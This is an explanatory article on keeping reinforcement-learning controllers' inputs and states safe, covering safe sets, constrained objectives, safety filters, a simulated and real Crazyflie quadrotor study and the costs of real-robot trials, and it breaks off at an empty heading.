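# Why it is hard to keep a reinforcement learning controller's inputs safe, and why simulation comes before real experiments

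## Control inputs, constraints and learning by trial

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. When used to control equipment, the program sends commands such as motor voltages, valve positions or drug doses, receives a numerical score for what happens next, and over many repetitions shifts toward the commands that scored well. Researchers have used it on small drones, robot arms, data centre cooling, fusion plasmas and insulin dosing. The program ordinarily learns that a command is bad by sending it. In a video game this only loses a few points, but with real equipment it can burn out a motor or push a patient's blood sugar dangerously low.

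### The control loop and learning from reward

Control engineers call the system they control the plant, whether it is a drone or a distillation column. They describe it by its state: the quantities that, together with the commands, determine what the plant does next. For a car approaching a wall, the state is the distance to the wall and the speed. At each time step the controller reads measurements of the state and sends a command, the input, which reinforcement learning researchers call an action. The plant moves to a new state and the loop goes round again, perhaps ten times a second. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write one turn of the loop as

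xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ), with uₖ = π(xₖ)

Here xₖ is the state at step k, uₖ is the input, wₖ is a disturbance such as a gust of wind, and f is the plant's dynamics. The policy π is the rule that maps what the controller observes to the input it sends.

A traditional control engineer works out the policy π from a model of f. In reinforcement learning, the designer instead specifies a reward, a number that measures how well the controller is doing at each step. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, usually with the reward k steps ahead multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return, averaged over the possible disturbances and starting states.

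The policy is usually a neural network, a function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. In each round of training, the controller runs the current policy and records states, inputs and rewards. An algorithm then estimates which small change in the weights would raise the expected return, and makes that change. Suppose that at 40 metres from the wall the policy brakes on some runs and coasts on others, and the runs with braking earn more. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make braking more likely at that distance. Methods of this type are called "model-free" because they don't require knowledge of f. According to Schoellig and colleagues, the model-free methods most suitable for control problems need very little prior knowledge, but they are "extremely data hungry" and carry no safety guarantee.

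The comparison between braking and coasting works only if the policy sometimes does each. Exploration means trying inputs whose results are uncertain in order to learn from them. One common method picks a random input with some small probability, and another adds random noise to every input. When Schoellig and colleagues trained a policy to balance a pole on a moving cart, its performance fluctuated during training and at times got worse. The random inputs partly caused these fluctuations, which are harmless on a simulated cart.

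### Limits on the input and limits on the state

A constraint limits either inputs or states, and input limits are much easier to enforce. If a motor tolerates at most 5 volts, one line of code can replace any higher value with 5. This method, called clipping, enforces the limit whatever the policy computes, even if training has gone badly.

Clipping the inputs does not guarantee that the state stays within its limits, because the state depends on the whole history of inputs and on the plant's own momentum. If a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) on a straight road toward a wide wall, and its brakes can slow it by at most 8 m/s², its shortest stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration: 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres. At 24 metres from the wall, still moving at 20 m/s, the car satisfies the state constraint (distance above zero), and every input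 so far may have respected the limits of the pedals, but it can no longer avoid a crash. Under full braking it reaches the wall two seconds later at 4 m/s, and under gentler braking it arrives faster. To stop in time, it had to begin braking fully by the 25-metre mark, a twentieth of a second earlier. The input at that point may have been no more than coasting, which clipping would not have changed because it is within the pedal limits.

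Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state. The paper *Inevitable Collision States* defines it as a state from which a collision eventually occurs no matter what trajectory the robot follows. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, points out that the region of such states almost coincides with the obstacle at low speed and grows with the square of the speed.

The problem can also arise without a wall. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, uses the example of an upright pendulum that a motor has to keep within 0.3 radians (17 degrees) of vertical. The pendulum is a 2 kg mass on a 1 metre rod, and the motor can apply at most 3 newton-metres of torque. Gravity exerts a torque of about 20 times the sine of the angle, in newton-metres, which exceeds the motor's limit beyond 0.15 radians. A pendulum at rest at 0.2 radians therefore satisfies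 every constraint, but no permitted input can hold it up. The same is true of a pendulum at rest anywhere in the outer half of the permitted range.

What a controller needs, then, is a smaller set of states than the constraints alone describe. A safe set is a set of states that meet every constraint and from which some permitted input always keeps the plant in the set. For the car it is

distance ≥ speed² / 16

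which gives 25 metres at 20 m/s and 6.25 metres at 10 m/s. Full braking is the input that keeps the car inside. While the car brakes at 8 m/s², the distance to the wall and the distance it needs for stopping shrink at exactly the same rate, so a car that starts with enough room keeps enough room. (Control theorists call a set with this property control invariant.)

Whether an input is safe depends on the plant's state when the input arrives. At 26 metres and 20 m/s, the car is inside the safe set. If the controller then sends "coast" for a tenth of a second, the car travels 2 metres and ends up at 24 metres, outside the set. At 60 metres, the same input is safe. A fixed list of forbidden inputs cannot capture this, so engineers who want protection at every step add a safety filter, which checks each proposed input against the current state and changes it if necessary.

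### Averages, probabilities and hard limits

The simplest way to include a constraint in reinforcement learning is to subtract points when the policy breaks it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy may still collide despite a penalty of −100 if the collision leads to more reward elsewhere or if the designer scaled the penalty wrongly. Suppose a fast driving style earns 2 points more per run than a careful one, before penalties, but crashes in one run out of a hundred. Its expected penalty is only 1 point per run, so it has the higher expected return, and an algorithm that maximizes return well will learn it.

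Researchers therefore often keep safety out of the reward and give it an account of its own. In a constrained Markov decision process, the standard framework for safe reinforcement learning, each step produces a reward r and also a cost c that measures safety violations. The problem becomes:

maximise E[r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d

E is the expected value, the average over many runs, and d is the budget. The constraint limits only the average cost, so individual runs can still be unsafe. For example, if the cost is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and d is 0.01, a policy that crashes in about 100 out of 10,000 runs satisfies the constraint. The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) makes the same point about a chemical process with a maximum temperature, where the cost penalises every entry into the hot region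 but the constraint does not prohibit any single entry.

An average can also hide how unevenly cost is distributed across runs. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with a budget of 25 that incurs no cost in 90 of 100 runs and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which is within budget, but one run in ten costs four times the budget. The usual training method cannot correct this. It maximises the return minus λ times the amount by which the mean cost exceeds the budget d, and raises the multiplier λ while the mean cost is above d. Two policies with the same mean cost therefore get the same correction, even if one incurs a small cost in every run and the other incurs a very large cost in a few.

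Tetteh and Fleming then measured the worst runs of five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks. The average cost in the worst tenth of runs was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. In eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task, the mean cost was also over the limit, so the mean alone was enough to show the failure. In the ninth, constrained policy optimization kept its mean cost to 19, under the limit of 25, but its worst tenth of runs still averaged 139. It also did the task badly, with a return of 2.9, while the best algorithms reached more than 25. On a task dense with hazards, stricter penalties drove the return toward zero before they brought the worst runs within the limit. On two simulated running tasks, however, several methods controlled the worst runs and kept a good return, so the trade-off between safety and return depends heavily on the task.

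Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, sort safety guarantees into three levels. The lowest level covers soft constraints, which the method only encourages the policy to respect, for example through a penalty or an average-cost budget. The middle level is a probabilistic guarantee that the constraint holds at each time step with at least a stated probability. How strict this is depends on the step rate. At ten steps a second, a probability of 0.999 per step allows an average of up to 36 violations an hour. The highest level is a hard guarantee that the constraint holds at every step of every run. Brunke and colleagues note that designers mix the levels in practice, setting hard limits on inputs and often only soft ones on states.

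*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy selected for a trial keeps its expected cost within budget. Because this limits only the expected cost, an individual run can still exceed the budget.

Brunke and colleagues write that even a hard guarantee can only come from the assumptions that go into the problem. For example, the car travelling at 20 m/s, 26 metres from the wall, is safe if its brakes deliver 8 m/s². On a wet road where they deliver only 5 m/s², it needs 40 metres to stop and hits the wall at nearly 12 m/s. A designer who wants the guarantee to hold in rain has to assume 5 m/s² from the start, and the car will then brake earlier than it needs to whenever the road is dry.

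### Why learning makes it harder

All of this applies to any controller, including a hand-designed one that never changes. A controller that is still learning has further problems, beginning with exploration. Suppose the policy's preferred input is 2, in the actuator's units, exploration adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the equipment tolerates inputs up to 5. The limit is three standard deviations above the mean, so each input has a 0.00135 probability of exceeding it. At ten inputs a second, about 49 of the 36,000 inputs in an hour exceed the limit. If the preferred input drifts up to 3 during training, about 820 do. Clipping reduces each of these inputs to 5, which enforces the input limit but does not keep the state safe. According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), an ordinary learning agent "executes undesired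 actions multiple times" before it learns what earns the most reward.

Harm also tends to come well after the input that caused it. In the braking example, the car hits the wall two seconds after the crash becomes unavoidable. At ten inputs a second, the controller sends about 20 more inputs in that time, all of them full braking, so the raw record shows hard braking followed by a crash. The algorithm can identify the earlier input that caused the crash only by comparing many runs, some of which must end in a crash.

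Longer delays are worse because a reward k steps later is weighted by γᵏ. With γ at 0.99, a penalty 20 steps away keeps 82% of its value. If a motor overheats 100 seconds later, or 1,000 steps ahead, a penalty of 100 points shrinks to 0.004. A designer can raise γ, but the controller must then evaluate each input over a longer and noisier future, which usually takes more data.

Inspecting the finished policy does not solve the problem either. A suitable last layer can easily bound a neural network's output, as Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024) observe in *POLICEd RL*. It is much harder to verify that the network and the plant together never break a state constraint. Each input changes the state, the network responds to the new state, and an hour of operation chains 36,000 such steps. The state varies continuously, but tests cover only the states someone thought to test. Krasowski and colleagues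 cite evidence that trained policies do poorly in states unlike those encountered in training, and a plant is likely to be in such a state when something has gone wrong.

A known safe set would help with these problems, since a policy that never leaves it can explore freely inside it. The car's safe set took one formula and one number, the brakes' deceleration of 8 m/s². Together they amount to a model of the plant, which model-free learning is meant to avoid. Krasowski and colleagues state that hard guarantees during learning need a model that covers all the plant's behaviour relevant to safety, and that their methods do not apply where none exists. The model may be simpler than the plant, provided it errs on the side of caution. Building one is still slow, and Wabersich and colleagues count it among the most time-consuming parts of designing a safety-critical controller.

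Even with a perfect model, working out which states are safe can take an enormous amount of computation. The classical method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, lays a grid over all possible states and works backward from the forbidden ones to find every state that leads to them. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the state. At 100 grid points per quantity, the car, with two quantities, needs 10,000 points. A drone has twelve quantities (position, orientation and the rates of change of both), so it needs 10²⁴ points, far more than any computer can handle. Methods that need less computation generally certify only part of the true safe set, so they rule out some safe inputs.

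Bouvier and colleagues found a way to partly work around the missing model. Next to the forbidden region, they force the network into a simple linear form so that its control inputs push the state away. Instead of the plant's equations, they use a numerical estimate of how far the plant departs from linear behaviour. Their proof holds only for the policy after training, so it doesn't protect the trials. It also covers only quantities whose rate of change the input sets directly. This excludes a car's distance to a wall, because the brakes change the car's speed, which then changes the distance. The controller has to look further ahead when there is more inertia between the input and the constrained quantity.

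A team that wants to train on the real plant must therefore either let the policy try inputs freely and accept the damage from unsafe trials, or keep every trial well inside what it already knows to be safe. Brunke and colleagues give costly hardware failures as a reason to want safety during learning as well as afterwards. But cautious trials are slow, and they reveal little about where the limits lie, since a car that never comes within 100 metres of the wall yields no data on how it behaves at 30 metres. Training can take a long time even without caution. If a method needs a million inputs, a plant that takes ten a second needs 28 hours, and one that takes an input every five minutes needs nine and a half years.

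A simulator is a program that computes how the plant would respond. Simulated crashes break nothing, and a computer can run years of trials in hours or days. But simulation introduces the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how the simulator and the plant respond to the same inputs. For example, a policy that learned in simulation to brake 25 metres from a wall will hit a real wall if the real brakes need more than 25 metres to stop.

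## Correcting a quadrotor's inputs before they are applied

The Crazyflie 2.0 is a small four-rotor drone that robotics laboratories use for experiments. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained policies to fly it along a figure of eight. At each time step the policy proposed an input, and a safety filter either passed it to the drone or replaced it with the nearest input it could certify as safe. Engineers typically add the filter after designing the controller, but this study tested the effect of using it during training.

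### The closest permitted input

Wabersich and colleagues start from an ideal filter. It would choose the entire future sequence of inputs so that the plant never breaks a constraint and the total change to the policy's inputs, summed over all time, is as small as possible. No filter can compute this, because the policy produces its later inputs only once the plant reaches the later states. A practical filter solves a smaller problem at every time step. Given the current state x and the proposed input u′, it solves

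minimise ‖u − u′‖² over all permitted inputs u, subject to f(x, u) ∈ S

Here f(x, u) is the next state according to the model, and ‖u − u′‖² is the squared distance between the two inputs. S is a safe set, meaning that from every state in S, some permitted input keeps the plant in S. If the proposed input keeps the plant in S, the smallest distance is zero and the filter leaves the input unchanged. Otherwise, the filter sends the nearest input that keeps the plant in S. Since the next state is also in S, the problem has a solution at the next step too.

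Take the car approaching a wall, whose safe set is distance ≥ speed² / 16 if the brakes deliver 8 m/s². The car is 27.5 metres away at 20 m/s, and the policy proposes to accelerate at 3 m/s² for the next 0.1 seconds. An acceleration of a raises the speed to 20 + 0.1a and uses up 2 + 0.005a metres, so the filter requires

25.5 − 0.005a ≥ (20 + 0.1a)² / 16

The largest acceleration that satisfies this is about 1.95 m/s², so the filter reduces the proposed 3 m/s² to that value. The car is then travelling at 20.2 m/s and is 25.49 metres from the wall, exactly the distance it needs to stop. From then on, the filter allows only full braking.

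Accelerating and then braking as hard as possible is safe but unpleasant. A barrier condition makes the correction more gradual. The designer describes the safe set with a function b that is positive inside the set and zero on its edge, called a control barrier function. For the car, b can be the distance to the wall minus speed² / 16, which is the spare distance in metres, 2.5 at the start of the example. Schoellig and colleagues write the condition as

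b(xₖ₊₁) − b(xₖ) ≥ −α(b(xₖ))

where α is an increasing function, zero at zero, with α(r) never larger than r. It limits how much of the margin a single step may use. With α(r) = r the car may use all 2.5 metres at once, and the filter again allows 1.95 m/s². With α(r) = r/2, at least 1.25 metres must remain after the step, and the filter replaces the proposed acceleration with braking at about 3 m/s². A stricter α makes the car brake earlier and more gently, but it also overrides inputs that were perfectly safe.

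Checking this condition takes one step of prediction, so the filter needs little computation. There is a formula for b for the car, but for most nonlinear plants a barrier function is hard to construct.

### Planning a route to a small safe set

A predictive filter does not need a description of the whole safe set. It needs only a small one, called the terminal set, in which a simple controller can hold the plant indefinitely. For a drone this might be a region of slow flight close to hovering. The filter accepts an input if it can find a short plan that starts with that input and ends in the terminal set without breaking a constraint on the way. At each time step it solves

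minimise ‖u₀ − u′‖² over the inputs u₀, u₁, …, u_T₋₁

subject to:

- x₀ is the current state
- xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ) for every step of the plan
- every xᵢ and uᵢ satisfies the constraints
- x_T lies in the terminal set

The filter sends only u₀ to the plant. At the next time step, it measures the new state and plans again. If the model is right, the filter will find a plan, because the unused part of the old plan still works and the simple controller can add one more step at the end. The safe set consists of all the states from which a plan exists, but it is never written down.

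The terminal set for the car could be "standing still in front of the wall". By planning, the filter then finds that it can allow about 1.9 m/s² and still stop, which is nearly the same answer as before, without using the formula speed² / 16. The plan must be long enough for the car to stop, which takes 2.5 seconds, or 25 steps, from 20 m/s. A filter that plans only 20 steps ahead cannot bring the car to rest from any speed above 16 m/s, so at 20 m/s it would find no plan even a kilometre from the wall. Planning further ahead certifies more states but takes more computation at every step. According to Schoellig and colleagues, the optimisation problem is a quadratic program, a standard and fairly easy type, when the model and constraints are linear. For a nonlinear plant it is nonconvex, so a solver can get stuck on a poor solution or miss a valid plan. A variant called model predictive shielding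 needs less computation because it skips the optimisation. It simulates the proposed input followed by a fixed backup controller, and switches to the backup controller if the simulated run does not end safely.

All of these filters depend on the model. Suppose the car's real brakes deliver only 7 m/s², but the filter assumes 8 m/s². The filter has let the car get within 25.49 metres of the wall at 20.2 m/s, which would be just enough room to stop with the assumed brakes. With the real brakes the car needs 29.1 metres, so it hits the wall at about 7 m/s despite braking fully all the way. The filter's check first fails after a tenth of a second of braking, when the car is 23.5 metres away at 19.5 m/s and the formula gives a stopping distance of nearly 23.8 metres. By then no permitted input can prevent the crash. A filter built for 7 m/s² would have required 28.6 metres at 20 m/s and would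 already have been braking.

The Crazyflie filter allows for such errors by assuming that the true next state lies within some distance w of the predicted one. It plans a tube instead of a single trajectory. The tube is a sequence of sets that contain every state the drone might reach given errors of up to w, and the whole tube has to satisfy the constraints. A larger w protects against larger model errors but leaves the drone less room to move.

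If the model is inaccurate, the plant can end up, like the car, in a state from which the filter finds no plan. Engineers commonly soften the state constraints to deal with this, which lets the plan exceed a limit at a steep penalty. Schoellig and colleagues note that in convex problems, a large enough penalty ensures that the filter exceeds a limit only when no plan could respect it. Pizarro Bejarano and his co-authors softened the state constraints in their filter, so it always found a plan but no longer strictly guaranteed that the state would stay within its limits.

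### Why a finished policy can do badly behind a filter

A policy trained without a filter learns how the quadrotor responds to its inputs. Once a filter replaces some of those inputs, the quadrotor no longer responds to the policy as it did in training. The policy may propose the same unsafe input repeatedly, with the filter stopping it each time. The quadrotor then receives inputs that alternate rapidly between the policy's and the filter's, an effect called chattering, which wastes energy and makes the flight jerky.

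Wabersich and colleagues show the effect on the upright pendulum described earlier. Their simplest filter passes on the desired torque while the pendulum is inside a safe set, and applies a stabilising controller for 0.01 seconds whenever the pendulum reaches the edge. They tested it with a desired torque that pushed as hard as possible first one way and then the other for six seconds. The filter kept the pendulum safe, but the torque switched rapidly back and forth near the edge of the set, and the set covered only a small part of the permitted states.

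A filtered policy can also stop before finishing its task. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, simulated a car with four learned policies, one for each of four parking spaces, and weights that express which space looks best at the moment. A conventional predictive filter followed the manoeuvre with the highest weight. When a wall blocked the way to that space, the filter stopped the car safely in front of the wall, and the car did not park in any of 50 runs. Jun and Joa's filter compares its plan with all four manoeuvres together and can turn the car toward another space. With this filter, the car parked in 98 or 99 of 100 runs, depending on how far ahead the filter planned, and had no collisions. Both tests used the same policies, so the conventional filter's design was partly responsible for the failures to park.

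### Training in simulation with the filter in place

The simulated Crazyflie was described by twelve state variables, and the policy set the thrust of each rotor 50 times a second. The task was to follow a moving point around a figure of eight in five seconds, or 250 steps. Each step earned a reward of exp(−2 × squared distance to the point), which is 1 for perfect tracking, so the highest possible return was 250. The constraints limited each velocity to 2 m/s, the tilt angles to 0.5 radians and the rotation rates to 2 radians per second. They also confined the drone to a space 5% smaller than the figure of eight, so a policy that tracked the point perfectly would break them.

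The team trained the policies with proximal policy optimization, a widely used model-free algorithm, and made three changes to the usual training procedure:

- **Filtering the inputs.** The drone receives the corrected input. The algorithm records the input that the policy proposed, together with the reward and next state that the correction produced, so in effect the filter becomes part of the plant.
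- **Penalising corrections.** The reward falls by α times the squared size of the correction (a weight, unrelated to the barrier function's α). This penalises an unsafe proposal immediately, before any constraint is broken.
- **Safe starts.** The simulator draws a random starting state and draws again if the filter cannot find a plan from it.

The experiments covered every combination of filtering inputs, penalising corrections and using safe starts. Each version was trained five times and tested from 100 certified starting states. Filtering brought violations during training close to zero. Penalising corrections made the inputs smoother and raised the return, and safe starts greatly sped up learning. The version with all three had the best return and the fewest violations.

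A second comparison was between this full version and ordinary training, with and without a penalty for breaking a constraint. The study's measure of chattering is the rate of change of the inputs, and all the figures come from simulation.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Rate of change of inputs (with filter) | Training steps that broke a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
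| Ordinary, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| Ordinary, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| Filtered, correction penalty 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| Filtered, correction penalty 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |

Adding the filter after ordinary training reduced the return by about a tenth, from 222.1 to 200.2. Training with the filter in place recovered a good part of that loss, but a penalty of 0.1 for each violation recovered nearly as much. The best filtered policy's return was about 4 points higher than with the penalty, which is less than the run-to-run variation of around 14 points. On this evidence, the filter improved the finished policy little more than a well-chosen penalty could.

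The difference was much larger during training. Ordinary training broke a constraint on at least two-thirds of its steps, whichever penalty the team chose. That figure is probably high partly because the reference path left the permitted space and because each simulated run continued after a violation. With the filter, the share was 0.22%, and the team attributed these remaining violations to the softened constraints. At 50 steps a second, that is still about 400 steps with violations an hour. The finished policies broke no constraints in the simulated tests as long as the filter stayed on.

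Versions trained with filtering and safe starts also passed a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps than ordinary training without a penalty. However, each step took five times as long to compute (11.6 milliseconds against 2.3), so on a computer the filtered training would have taken about twice as long to reach that return. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Filter for Multicopter Collision-Free Tracking under disturbances* (2024), which used the newer Crazyflie 2.1, likewise reports that filtering throughout training usually takes longer than adding the filter at the end. On a real drone, though, a step lasts 20 milliseconds however fast the computer is, so 2.5 times fewer steps would mean 2.5 times less flying.

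The third row of the table shows a side effect. The policy with the highest filtered return scored only 31.2 when the team removed the filter. In the car example, policies that propose 3 m/s² and 5 m/s² both end up with 1.95 and earn the same reward, so training does not favor the safer proposal. A correction penalty makes the safer proposal earn more. With a penalty weight of 10, the policy flew equally well, on average, with and without the filter. But every policy broke constraints without the filter, so the filter was still needed.

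### The real flights

All training took place in simulation. For the flights, the team trained new policies in a simulator that also ran the Crazyflie's onboard software. They added noise and varied the simulator's uncertain parameters during training, which is called domain randomization. The task was simpler than before. The drone flew a flat figure of eight twice in 15 seconds, and the policy chose only the desired roll and pitch angles, 25 times a second, while a conventional onboard controller handled the rest. The limits were 0.95 metres from the centre in each direction, 2 m/s and 0.25 radians.

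The filter needed a model of the real drone, and the team could not get one without real experiments. They flew the drone using policies trained in the ordinary way, with no filter running, and fitted a linear model to the flight data. A small laboratory drone can survive such flights. An operator whose plant cannot tolerate an unfiltered policy would need other data, such as records from an existing controller.

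The largest one-step model error the team measured, combining errors in position, speed and angle, was 0.1267, about six times the 0.0205 of the first simulator. Because the data contained many outliers, they set w, the filter's allowance for model error, to the mean error plus three standard deviations, 0.0515. The filter's guarantee therefore did not cover some of the errors they had already observed. To allow for the full 0.1267, the filter would have had to keep the drone further from its limits.

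Each policy flew five times with the filter on, and the highest possible return was 375. Ordinary training without a penalty gave a return of 263.5. Training with the filter gave up to 316.1, which is 20% more, and in another setting made the inputs 35% smoother, but no single setting achieved both. Ordinary training with a penalty of 1 per violation again came close to the best return, with 311.7, and gave the smoothest inputs of all. The policy that returned 316.1 changed its inputs 39% faster than the one trained with this penalty.

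The study counts violations in the simulated training for these flights but not in the flights themselves. The filtered versions broke a constraint on between 2.7% and 11.9% of training steps, depending on the correction penalty. That is well below the 47.7% for ordinary training without a penalty, but far above the 0.22% in the first simulator. Pizarro Bejarano and his co-authors suggest that a filter could allow training directly on a physical drone. Their results make that plausible for a drone that can tolerate some violations, but they did not try it. Even a rate of 2.7% would be too high for a system where one violation does lasting damage.

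### When a filter costs no performance

Engineers often assume that a filter makes a policy safer at the price of performance. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that under certain conditions there is no such price. They start from the largest possible safe set, which contains every state from which the plant can avoid failure for ever. An input is safe if it is certain to keep the plant in this set. A filter φ is perfect if it meets two requirements:

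- φ(x, u) is a safe input, whatever u the policy proposes
- φ(x, u) = u whenever u is already safe

The theorem has three parts. With a perfect filter, the plant never fails during training, whatever the learning algorithm does. An algorithm known to converge on ordinary problems also converges with the filter in place. If the trained policy comes within ε of the best return achievable with the filter, then the policy and filter together come within ε of the best return any policy could achieve without ever failing.

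The highest achievable return is the same whether a policy proposes inputs to the filter or chooses safe inputs directly. The filter returns only safe inputs and leaves safe proposals unchanged, so as the proposed input u runs through all possible values, φ(x, u) runs through exactly the safe inputs. Choosing the best proposal is therefore the same as choosing the best safe input, and the equations that define the highest achievable return are identical in the two cases. The filter can replace an unsafe input with any safe one, not just the closest, because a fully trained policy can propose the input it needs.

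The proof assumes that every run starts in the safe set, that the plant and the rewards do not change over time, that rewards are bounded, and that a perfect filter exists. Safe starts are often achievable, since a drone can begin each run at a hover. An unchanging plant is a reasonable approximation over a few minutes but not over months of wear. The proof also assumes that learning converges, which is a strong assumption. The convergence proofs that carry over to this setting mostly concern idealised algorithms, and training a large neural network usually comes with no such proof.

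A perfect filter is the hardest condition to meet. It requires the exact boundary of the safe set, and any allowance for model error moves that boundary inward. For a car travelling at 20 m/s, a filter designed for a wet road keeps the car 15 metres further from the wall than braking on a dry road requires, and no amount of training can remove that extra distance. The Crazyflie filter was too strict because it planned only 0.4 seconds ahead and allowed for model error, but also too lenient because its constraints were softened.

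The theorem does not give the cost of an imperfect filter. Jun and Joa offer a bound on it:

filtered return ≥ original return − √2 · γ · ε · √δ / (1 − γ)²

Here δ measures how much the filter changes the policy's inputs in the worst state, ε is the most that a single input can gain or lose compared with the policy's average, and γ is the discount factor. The bound is very loose for long tasks. With γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, it allows a loss of about 1,400, even though the return cannot exceed 100 when the reward is at most 1 per step.

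Oh and colleagues tested their result on a simulated car in two tasks, driving to a goal between pillars and circling inside walls. They had no formula for the safe set, so they trained a backup controller and a neural network that estimated which states were safe. One filter relied on the network's estimate and allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred when training without a filter. The other simulated up to 100 steps of the backup controller before accepting an input, and checked that the car came to a stop. It had no violations in five training runs on each task. Returns with either filter matched or exceeded those without one.

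These experiments support the theorem, but under favourable conditions. The filter that never failed could test each input in the simulator before using it, and a stationary car was certain to be safe because the walls and pillars never moved. Training the filter took two million simulated steps, compared with 100,000 for the goal task and 150,000 for the circling task, and the violation counts cover only the training of the task policy. For a real plant, those two million steps would have to come from a simulator, which would reintroduce the sim-to-real gap through the filter.

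### Filters that do not start from an exact model

Several studies in 2026 tried to reduce the amount of modelling a filter needs. *FAITH* (2026) trains the filter and the policy together, in separate modules, so that the method can handle plants with many state variables. Its task reward has no safety term, unlike the reward used on the Crazyflie, which penalised corrections. Its equivalence result is similar to Oh and colleagues' theorem and also holds for a perfect filter, but a filter that is still learning is imperfect and changes between policy updates.

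In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) keep the quadratic program of a predictive filter but learn its constraints by trial and error in simulation, instead of deriving them from a model as engineers normally do. Training rewards the filter for keeping the plant within its limits and for changing the proposed input as little as possible.

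In one test, the proposed inputs for a simulated pole on a cart contained heavy random disturbances. Without a filter, 85% of steps broke a constraint. An ordinary neural network trained as a filter reduced this to 9.6%, and the learned quadratic program reduced it to zero over 100 runs. The conventional predictive filter failed because its solver found no valid plan. In another test, where the cart had to follow a moving target, the system broke constraints on 68% of steps with the conventional filter and on 23% without a filter. The conventional filter planned with a linear approximation of a nonlinear system, so a filter with a poor model can evidently be worse than none.

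Yin and colleagues also derive a certificate for the finished filter. It involves searching over every state in a chosen safe set and every input a policy might propose, to find how far outside the set the next state could be. If even the worst case is inside, a plant that starts in the set never leaves it. This calculation requires the plant's dynamics to be linear and exactly known, so the method needs a model for the proof even though it needs none for training. The proof also assumes that the filter's quadratic program is solved exactly, whereas Yin and colleagues typically stop after about ten iterations to save time. They report no computed certificate for the filters they tested, so the evidence for those filters comes from the runs. A hundred runs without a violation are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 3%.

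Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, learn the model itself from data and have the filter avoid regions where the model is unreliable. They train several neural networks to predict the next state. Each network also estimates how much random noise the plant has. Where the training data are plentiful the networks agree, and where data are scarce their predictions diverge. For a single state quantity, the measure of certainty is

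noise variance / (noise variance + variance between the networks' predictions)

The certainty is close to 1 when the networks agree and close to 0 when they don't. For example, if the noise variance is 1 and the variance between the networks is 0.25, the certainty is 0.8. The filter solves the same planning problem as before, but certainty must stay above a threshold along the whole plan. Without this constraint, the optimiser would tend to choose plans that look better than they are because of errors in the model.

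The predicted sets provably contain every state the plant can reach, provided that the networks are unbiased in the certain region and never underestimate the noise, and that the plant's smoothness has a known limit. On the cart and pole, the predicted sets contained all 100,000 simulated trajectories. For the full training experiments, on a pendulum, the cart and pole and a drone with twelve state quantities, the team had to simplify the method, which they say breaks the formal guarantee. The simplified filter still caused far fewer violations than an earlier neural network filter and earned about the same return as training without a filter. All the experiments were simulated, and solving the planning problem is still too slow for real hardware.

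The method of Frauenknecht and colleagues also requires an initial controller that keeps the plant within a small safe region and supplies the first data. The filter then lets the policy explore outward from that region as new data make the model more certain.

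## Finding a robot arm's limits by real experiment

In *GoSafeOpt*, Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023) tuned the controller of a Franka Emika Panda, a robot arm with seven joints, through real trials beside a wall. Their method, also called GoSafeOpt, is designed never to let the arm hit the wall. It starts from controller settings that the engineers already know are safe and works outward from them, one trial at a time.

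### What unprotected trials cost

In *ROBEL*, Ahn, Zhu and colleagues (2019) built two cheap robots for reinforcement learning: a three-fingered hand for $3,500 and a four-legged walker for $4,200. Over about a year, the robots trained for roughly 14,000 hours across two sites and broke 29 motors, about one every 480 hours. These figures include the development period, and Ahn and colleagues say the finished robots were much more reliable. Repeated impacts also shook screws loose. Two algorithms learned to turn an object with the hand, but their policies still violated the safety limits on the hand's joints.

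Real trials also need someone to watch them. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot, whose parts cost $2,200, to walk from scratch in about an hour. They ran five 80-minute trials of each of two algorithms. One leg broke, and the team repaired it within 10 minutes. A person also had to pause the trials whenever the robot's legs got tangled in its cables. For one algorithm, the team cut the initial phase of random inputs from 5,000 steps to 2,000 (about four minutes), partly because random inputs could damage the robot.

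Some robots survive failure well. *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) reports 38 falls by a light two-legged robot, on surfaces including concrete. Apart from two failures caused by loose screws and glue, the falls did no damage, and the team could usually restart the robot within 3 to 5 seconds.

Training in a simulator avoids most of this wear, but it may not identify the best policy. Lupu and colleagues took ten policies trained in simulation and ran them on the real robot. All ten made it walk in the right direction, but the fastest in simulation was only sixth fastest in reality. This is a reason to do at least the final tuning on the real robot.

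### Predicting which settings are safe

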